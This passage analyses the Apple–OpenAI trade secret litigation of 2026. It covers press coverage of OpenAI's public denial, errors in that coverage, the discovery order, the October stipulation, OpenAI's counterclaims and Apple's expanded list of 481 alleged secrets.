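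Ulanoff pointed out that Apple had not confirmed the messages, though he doubted OpenAI would fabricate them. HotHardware had called them "raw" transcripts, but Dan Moren of Six Colors, a site about Apple, noticed that the font was wrong and concluded that OpenAI had probably re-created the conversations to look like Apple's Messages app. Readers were seeing OpenAI's edited copy, which could still be accurate, and Apple confirmed in its motion that Liu kept answering his former colleagues' questions.

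### Coverage of the motion to dismiss

OpenAI's motion two days later gave reporters new insults to quote. Axios wrote that the motion "bristles with digs at Apple" and counted its variations of "fail". MLex, a legal news service, took the headline of *OpenAI calls Apple's US trade secret case 'rotten to its core'* (2026) from the motion's harshest phrase. Reuters led with OpenAI's assertion that it was building something "entirely new" and described the case as a battle over devices that could draw consumers away from the iPhone.

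Axios distinguished the post from the motion, but it summarized the post as a claim that OpenAI "never sought" Apple's secrets. OpenAI had written that it does not have them. The difference matters because a company can have a rival's files without having sought them.

Bloomberg's story, which Claims Journal republished, was more cautious about Liu than much of the earlier coverage. It reported that the published texts "purport to show" a request for help. It also quoted the motion's argument that many of the former employees' actions were attempts to help Apple "at Apple's request", which OpenAI's post had argued only about Liu.

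Bloomberg and MacRumors reported that OpenAI had until 17 August to answer the injunction request. That deadline apparently moved, since KNTS later gave it as 31 August in *Apple fires back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss its trade secret lawsuit*.

### Errors in the coverage

Several mistakes in these reports could mislead someone trying to reconstruct the dispute:

- iClarified attributed "careless, aggressive and oddly personal" to the motion to dismiss, while KNTS correctly placed it in the post.
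- iPhone in Canada dated the post to Sunday night and Heisler to Tuesday. OpenAI dates it Monday 3 August. It cannot have appeared on Sunday, because it answers a motion that Apple filed on Monday. Tuesday is a more understandable slip, since late Monday evening in California is already Tuesday on the East Coast.
- HotHardware wrote that Apple's complaint was about documents in Liu's iCloud account. Apple's motion says the downloads came from a different system. This is probably the most serious error, because the published messages would be a good answer to an accusation about iCloud.
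- The Decoder reported that Liu ended the group conversation of 5 March by calling it "highly irregular". The objection almost certainly came from one of the Apple employees on the thread, so the mistake makes Liu look more cautious than he was.
- TechRadar called Liu "Lui Chang" and reported that Apple's lawyer had confused him with Che Chang. The other man in the email mix-up was Wang.
- SiliconANGLE called Tan a plaintiff. He is a defendant.
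- Bloomberg's story put OpenAI's motion to dismiss a day after Apple's injunction request. The gap was two days.

### Writers who follow Apple

John Gruber checked the post most thoroughly. On Daring Fireball, he compared it with Apple's injunction motion, including a footnote about which storage system was at issue, and concluded that the messages "do not contradict Apple's claims at all" because they were about iCloud. He couldn't understand why OpenAI was treating the lawsuit as a public relations problem.

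Gruber had written about Apple's odd use of employees' personal iCloud accounts the day before, so he was not simply taking Apple's side. But he overstated two points. He wrote that Chang "never did respond to Apple's lawyers", although Chang had written to two of Apple's in-house lawyers to ask about Gross. He also described the February letter, which OpenAI had not published, as an accusation that OpenAI was stealing trade secrets.

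*OpenAI Open Letter Responds to Apple Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who was more careful about the same letter. The commenter objected that the emails prove only that Apple sent some attachments. Without the attachments, OpenAI can't show that Apple failed to raise its allegations. Few of the news reports made this point.

Tsai also quotes William Gallagher of AppleInsider, who listed what OpenAI had left out, including the laptop Liu allegedly kept and the documents Tan allegedly emailed to himself. Gallagher thought OpenAI's own messages seemed to prove the allegation about the laptop, but they don't, because the laptop Liu mentions in them was still at Apple. The MacBook that Liu's lawyers later handed over is much better evidence for that allegation.

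Reece (2026), a software developer, was one of the few in this group to lean toward OpenAI. He thought Apple was "clearly worried" about OpenAI's device and was skeptical of any company of Apple's size using lawyers to stop a competitor. His argument was about Apple's motives, and he did not discuss the documents.

Siegler called OpenAI's account of the February emails "fairly disingenuous" but found its paragraph on Liu much fairer. He reasoned that anybody who has left a job knows what it is like when an old colleague asks for help. He thought the messages suggested bad judgment by Liu and the Apple employee more than a coordinated theft. The Information's story about Apple's iCloud problem appeared just as OpenAI was making the same complaint, which felt to him "a bit strategically leaky", though he had no evidence that OpenAI was the source.

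Siegler also thought it looked "weird, at best" that OpenAI had not published Liu's conversations with Peng.

### Arguing a pending case in public

Moren thought a company with real evidence should save it for court, and was reminded of the old advice that lawyers with neither the facts nor the law on their side should pound the table. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which did take its evidence to court two days later. Raconteur's *OpenAI responds to Apple's trade secrets lawsuit* more plausibly explained the post as an attempt to challenge Apple's claims to urgency and diligence before a judge ruled on them.

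OpenAI had responded similarly in 2024, Tech Brew noted, when it published Elon Musk's emails to fight his lawsuit over its nonprofit mission. Musk withdrew that suit but filed a similar one a few months later. According to Siegler, OpenAI eventually won, but publishing the emails had not prevented a trial or embarrassing disclosures. Siegler believed Apple's real goal was discovery, which would let it look into what its former employees were building, and if so, a blog post was unlikely to discourage it.

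Tech Brew suggested that the post could still have some effect on a jury, but any trial was a long way off. Axios said the case could last for years.

The lawyers quoted in the coverage mostly discussed the merits of the case. In July, Mark Lemley talked about hiring, and for its September article AppleInsider asked an attorney about Apple's security. The criticism of OpenAI's decision to publish came from journalists and bloggers.

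Legal ethics rules probably did not prevent OpenAI from responding publicly. California's Rule of Professional Conduct 3.6 prohibits lawyers in a case from making public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice it. But the rule applies to lawyers more than to their clients, and it allows lawyers to repeat what is in the public record and to answer recent publicity that their side did not start. OpenAI took a greater risk with its denial. A party can generally use its opponent's statements as evidence, so Apple can ask OpenAI's witnesses how the company knew that it had none of Apple's secrets.

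### Apple's statements to the press

Apple's only specific comment in early August was to The Information, about iCloud. When Fortune asked about OpenAI's post on 4 August, Apple's representatives did not immediately respond. Reporters use that phrase when they have no answer by publication, so it doesn't mean Apple refused to comment. OpenAI's spokesperson referred Fortune to the post without adding anything.

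After OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss, Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters. It referred Bloomberg to its statement from the day it sued, which praised Apple's teams and said that "significant evidence has emerged" of wrongdoing. That statement predated the post by more than three weeks, so it did not address anything in it. It was also milder than the complaint, because it accused only "individuals employed by OpenAI" of taking confidential information, while the complaint also accuses the company.

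Apple's spokespeople are not known to have answered the post in any detail later that month. Apple had less need to, since its accusations were already in public court documents and reporters quoted them freely. But because Apple stayed silent, reporters who worked mainly from OpenAI's post tended to miss Apple's explanation of the February emails, which was in its injunction motion.

Apple's fullest public reply was its 19 August court filing opposing the motion to dismiss. KNTS thought the filing's sharpest line was about a manager's question. That line responded to the messages OpenAI had published 16 days earlier.

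## Has OpenAI's claim that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets held up?

The claim has not held up in the broad form OpenAI published, although no court has found it false. In October the judge said he would probably grant the injunction that OpenAI had called unnecessary, and OpenAI agreed to restrictions instead. Apple has since accused Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of copying his whole work laptop before he left Apple. There is much less public evidence that any of Apple's information ended up in an OpenAI product.

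### What the denial covers

In its post, OpenAI claimed that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and that an injunction was therefore unnecessary. OpenAI's executives could not want Apple's secrets even if some of their engineers had kept Apple files. An engineer could also keep files for years without using them in a product.

If OpenAI meant only its own servers and official projects, its claim not to have Apple's secrets could be true even if an employee had Apple files on a laptop at home. A court might not accept that distinction, since a company can be liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs. The denial also covers only trade secrets, not all Apple files, so OpenAI could concede that an employee has an Apple document and still argue that nothing in it is secret or valuable enough to qualify as a trade secret.

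The claim was doubtful from the start if "we" includes OpenAI's employees. Earlier in the same post, OpenAI argued that even conscientious people can leave Apple with access to files they don't know about. If so, OpenAI could hardly be sure that none of the 400 or more former Apple employees on its staff had such access.

OpenAI also had little time to check. *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apple served its first list of 104 allegedly stolen secrets on 3 August, the day OpenAI published the post. So OpenAI denied having them either before it saw the list or within hours of receiving it.

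OpenAI seems to have chosen its words more carefully since then. In an October court filing quoted by Claims Journal, it said it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era" and had "no need or desire" for Apple's trade secrets. In the passages quoted from that filing and from its August motion to dismiss, OpenAI doesn't deny having any.

### The filings of 31 August

OpenAI formally opposed the injunction on 31 August. It called Apple's allegations a "witch hunt", Axios reported, and argued that Apple had not done enough to protect itself and was likely to lose.

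Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers the plaintiff's likelihood of success, irreparable harm, which side would suffer more, and the public interest. OpenAI's denial helps it on irreparable harm, because if it has none of Apple's secrets, it can't do further damage with them. But the denial also weakens any argument that an injunction would be a hardship, because an order not to use the secrets should have little effect on a company that neither has nor wants them. Inspections would still be a burden.

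The most specific support for the denial came from Tan. In a sworn statement on 30 August, quoted by Faisal, he said he had taken "diligent steps" to make sure all Apple information was gone from his personal devices. This is better evidence than anything OpenAI had published about Tan, because he could face penalties for lying under oath. But it covers only his personal devices, and it suggests that they had once held Apple information.

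*Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Apple presented its findings from Liu's MacBook on the day OpenAI filed its brief. Whatever the experts make of its contents, the laptop was Apple's, and Liu's lawyers handed it over only after OpenAI had published its post. So one of OpenAI's engineers, or his lawyers, probably still had an Apple computer when OpenAI wrote that it had none of Apple's secrets.

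OpenAI's lawyers have also spent more effort explaining Liu's downloads than denying them. If he downloaded the files, OpenAI can still argue that he has since deleted them, that they contain no trade secrets, or that the company never received them. Any of these arguments might succeed in court, but readers of the post would not have known that its denial depended on them.

Apple also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, Axios reported. The best-known support for this accusation is a June exchange between Liu and Peng. *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that Liu told Peng to wipe devices and she agreed. Apple says this proves that somebody deliberately destroyed key evidence, but agreeing to wipe devices doesn't prove that anyone wiped them. If someone did, OpenAI's denial might have been false in May even if it was accurate in August.

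### The discovery order of 13 October

OpenAI opposed Apple's request for expedited discovery, arguing partly that it was moot because ordinary discovery would begin soon. Apple replied that without a court order the defendants would "object, delay" and demand unrelated information in return, 9to5Mac reported.

Judge Davila granted part of Apple's request for early discovery on 13 October. He found Apple's concern about losing evidence "well-taken" (also in the summary of Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*) and noted that other courts had treated the risk that evidence would be destroyed as a good reason for early discovery.

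According to Bot Mutiny, the defendants had 14 days to produce the material he ordered, or five days for anything they had already collected for the case. Besides Liu and Peng's LINE conversations, they had to hand over:

- the forensic images they had already made. A forensic image is a complete copy of a device's storage, which can preserve logs and traces of deleted files.
- the guides, checklists, scripts and technical presentations that OpenAI used for interviewing Apple candidates for its consumer hardware group, including the robotics team.

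The judge also let Apple question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath within 30 days of receiving all the responses, but refused for now to let it question a fourth person. Apple could also seek testimony from representatives of OpenAI and io Products.

The interview documents are a good test of whether OpenAI wanted Apple's secrets. A guide from before the lawsuit with instructions to refuse confidential material would support OpenAI's claim about Tan's instructions, while one with requests for prototypes and design files would support Apple. OpenAI attached an interview guide to its motion to dismiss, so it presumably thinks that guide helps its case.

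Apple asked for everything on OpenAI's research and development of metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware. Those documents would best show whether OpenAI had used Apple's secrets, but Davila left them to ordinary discovery. The subjects overlap with some of Apple's most specific accusations, including the metal-finishing episode and Liu's alleged simulation, which he reportedly described as power conversion work. The order could therefore help Apple find out fairly soon what its former employees had taken, but Apple would have to wait longer to learn whether any of it had influenced OpenAI's designs.

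He also postponed a decision on every request that used the term "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous". If Apple still wanted that material, it had five days to discuss the term with the defendants and propose a narrower definition. OpenAI's lawyer Patrick Curran had made much the same objection in July.

Davila also agreed with OpenAI that Apple's requests were "quite broad", even after Apple had narrowed them, and that complying would be "onerous". The defendants had objected that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files. Davila called this objection "not entirely frivolous" but said it ignored the preliminary list of secrets Apple had already given them. OpenAI could no longer argue, as Curran had in July, that it had no idea what to look for.

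### The hearing of 14 October

At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, Claims Journal reported. An injunction would have been his first substantive ruling in the dispute. The remark was not a ruling, but he made it after both sides had submitted their evidence, so OpenAI's denial had evidently not persuaded him that an injunction was unnecessary.

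He may not have thought OpenAI itself had stolen anything. Apple's evidence is much stronger against Liu than against OpenAI, and the claim against Liu alone could support an injunction. OpenAI had also made this part of the request easier to grant by insisting that it had no use for the information.

Davila was more doubtful about Apple's proposed forensic inspection of all devices and repositories containing its trade secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit the inspections to a small number of employees. He said OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400, and knew who they were.

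That was a sensible concession, but it is somewhat at odds with Apple's claim in August of "misappropriation at the organizational level", which Apple made when it accused 11 more former employees. If only a few people took documents, the number of former Apple employees at OpenAI is weak evidence of theft. Still, a small group could implicate OpenAI if it included the head of the company's hardware business.

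### The October agreement

On the day of the hearing, news came out that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets. It would also collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The agreement was a stipulation, which a judge can turn into a binding order, and Davila approved it on 16 October. It bars the defendants from accessing, using or disclosing the disputed information. It also meant that Davila didn't have to rule on Apple's request for a preliminary injunction.

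The coverage doesn't name the 14 employees. Liu, Tan, Peng and the 11 others Apple mentioned in August add up to 14, but that may be a coincidence.

Most of the agreement resembles the five conditions Apple set in July for not seeking an injunction. The table compares those conditions, as 9to5Mac reported them, with the terms reported in October.

| Apple's condition | July talks | October agreement |
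|---|---|---|
| Stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information | OpenAI accepts, by Apple's account | OpenAI agrees not to access or use the disputed secrets |
| Halt any continuing use or disclosure | OpenAI accepts, by Apple's account | OpenAI agrees not to use or disclose them |
| Preserve all evidence | OpenAI accepts, by Apple's account | The forensic images preserve evidence on the devices they cover |
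| Allow forensic inspection of devices and accounts | No agreement | Images of 14 employees' devices, for inspection |
| Search OpenAI's own systems for Apple material | No agreement | Not among the reported terms |

Apple's main gain was the inspections. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) also singles out the defendants' agreement to a forensic inspection in its summary of the case. OpenAI limited the imaging to a small fraction of its former Apple employees. It also apparently avoided a general search of its own systems, which would have been a good way to test its claim that it has none of Apple's secrets.

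The agreement's terms don't support reading it as close to an admission, despite its timing. A company that has none of Apple's secrets gives up little by promising not to use them, and OpenAI had reportedly made a similar promise in July. The agreement also let OpenAI avoid a public ruling that Apple was likely to win. Such a ruling would have been especially unwelcome while OpenAI was preparing to go public with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

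The agreement doesn't vindicate OpenAI either. In its post, OpenAI called an injunction "completely unnecessary", but it ended up under a court-approved order that has much of the same effect. Claims Journal later wrote, accurately, that OpenAI had "voluntarily" agreed not to use the secrets, but the company had a strong incentive to agree once the judge said what he was likely to do. If OpenAI really has no use for the information, it could have accepted a binding order in August and contested only the inspections.

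### OpenAI's accusations against Apple

Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said a former employee, who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned to Apple, had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" to personal accounts. The files concerned at least one unreleased OpenAI device and included images of hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI also said this person had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to find out whether Apple had the information or had used it.

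Apple said it had policies to stop employees from using a former employer's confidential information and had found nothing to substantiate OpenAI's claims. It accused OpenAI of trying to distract from the evidence against its own employees. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple also objected that OpenAI had filed the accusation without notice, the same complaint OpenAI had made when Apple sued in July.

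Apple's denial has some of the same weaknesses as OpenAI's. A policy against using other companies' secrets doesn't show that everybody followed it, and OpenAI could say the same of Tan's instructions to his team. Apple did at least say it had looked for OpenAI's information, whereas OpenAI's post didn't mention a search. If the returning employee did present OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives, that would connect Apple as a company to the files. Apple has struggled to show a similar connection between OpenAI and Liu's files.

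On 27 November OpenAI, Tan, Liu and io Products brought counterclaims against Apple. The 81-page filing contains 12 counterclaims, according to Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*. They include theft of trade secrets under federal law, interference with contracts, and unfair competition under California law, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Supplier Access, Employee and Trade-Secret Claims Against Apple* (2026) groups the accusations into three subjects.

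OpenAI says Apple has been "coercing and threatening" manufacturers that work for both companies, including by demanding to know which of their staff are assigned to OpenAI. It accuses Apple of trying to "compete unfairly by any means available" (also quoted in Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI countersues Apple and accuses it of stealing trade secrets*). Apple has a legitimate reason to ask suppliers how they protect its information, particularly if one of them used Apple's metal-finishing process for OpenAI, but that would not justify threatening them to keep a rival out of the market.

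OpenAI accuses Apple of using unfair employment agreements and internal policies to "trap" people who want to leave. OpenAI's lawyers compared working at Apple to "Hotel California", the Eagles' song about a hotel that guests can never leave. More than 400 people did leave Apple for OpenAI, so any trap was not very effective, though the policies could still be unlawful.

OpenAI says Apple rehired someone who had spent six months at OpenAI and had seen its hardware roadmap and details of a new device (Gupta, 2026, *OpenAI files counterclaims against Apple in hardware secrets case*). This person sounds like the employee in the October filing, although EconoTimes describes that accusation as separate from the counterclaims.

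OpenAI also objects that Apple's case relies on unauthorized monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he resigned. If a judge agreed, Apple might face a legal claim over the monitoring, and perhaps limits on using the messages. But how Apple obtained the messages doesn't change what Liu wrote in them.

Apple called the countersuit a "transparent distraction", according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026). The counterclaims do little to support OpenAI's denial, since Apple's allegations about Liu and Tan could be true even if Apple bullied suppliers and took OpenAI's files.

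They may even weaken one of OpenAI's earlier arguments. In August, its lawyers argued that proprietary manufacturing processes and supplier relationships were generic categories, not trade secrets. By October, OpenAI was calling its own manufacturing data and supplier information highly confidential. OpenAI can reply that it was describing particular files, while Apple's complaint described whole fields of work. But that reply became somewhat weaker once Apple served a detailed list.

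### Apple's list of 481 secrets

Three days after the countersuit, on 30 November, Apple asked for permission to update its complaint. It said it had identified at least 481 stolen secrets and called them "the tip of the iceberg", according to Claims Journal's *Apple Alleges 481 Secrets Stolen by OpenAI Are 'Tip' of Iceberg* (2026). The July complaint was mostly about engineering, manufacturing and suppliers. Apple now says OpenAI also appears to have taken secrets about product strategy, costs, sales and personnel.

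AppleInsider reported the filing under the headline *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI* (2026), which treats Apple's allegations as established. As Faisal points out, the court has not yet decided whether the 481 items qualify as trade secrets, or whether OpenAI took any of them. The number means little, because Apple's lawyers could count one presentation as a single secret or as twenty. Apple also has more to prove if its list is longer.

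The most damaging new allegation is that Tan cloned his work MacBook onto a personal MacBook Air in late January 2024, less than two weeks before his last day. Apple says he used Migration Assistant, its tool for moving data between computers, and copied tens of thousands of confidential files and his entire work email account. Apple says the files include mock-ups of possible future products, component costs across several product generations, and presentations on pricing and strategy. They also allegedly include lists of employees' salaries and performance ratings, which would be more useful for recruiting Apple's engineers than for designing a device.

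Apple says Tan then tried to hide what he had done, and it calls his sworn statement about removing Apple's information "plainly false". He could have cloned the laptop in 2024 and later deleted everything Apple owned, in which case his statement might be accurate but incomplete. People may delete a former employer's files out of caution or to hide having taken them. The timing and method of any deletion would help show Tan's motive, as would any sign that he opened the files after leaving Apple.

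The alleged cloning happened more than a year before OpenAI agreed to buy io Products. If Apple is right, the cloning would show that Tan had Apple's files in early 2024, but Apple would still have to show that he kept them until he joined OpenAI, or used them at io or OpenAI. The allegation does more immediate damage to the credibility of OpenAI's post, in which the company vouched for Tan's respect for other companies' secrets without offering any documents.

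Apple has stronger evidence of use in Liu's case, if its experts are right. Qureshi reports that Apple now says Liu trained an AI agent to run circuit simulations using Apple's engineering logic, and that this increases the risk of its secrets spreading through OpenAI's development systems. If so, deleting the original schematic would not remove what Liu had built from it. But the defendants' expert found no evidence for the AI claim.

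Apple also says Liu used a software tool at OpenAI with the same name as one of Apple's internal engineering applications. He may have copied Apple's tool, or written a new one and reused the name. Comparing the code would give much better evidence than the name does.

OpenAI responded to Apple's November filing by pointing to its countersuit, Claims Journal reported. The countersuit was three days old by then, so it is unlikely to specifically answer the new allegations. OpenAI's promise not to use the disputed secrets remains in force, but it is unclear whether the promise automatically covers the 377 secrets Apple has added since August.

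As of 2 December, Davila had not decided whether to allow the amended complaint. If he does, Apple will have seven days to file it and the defendants will have 30 days to respond. The trial date is 19 July 2027.
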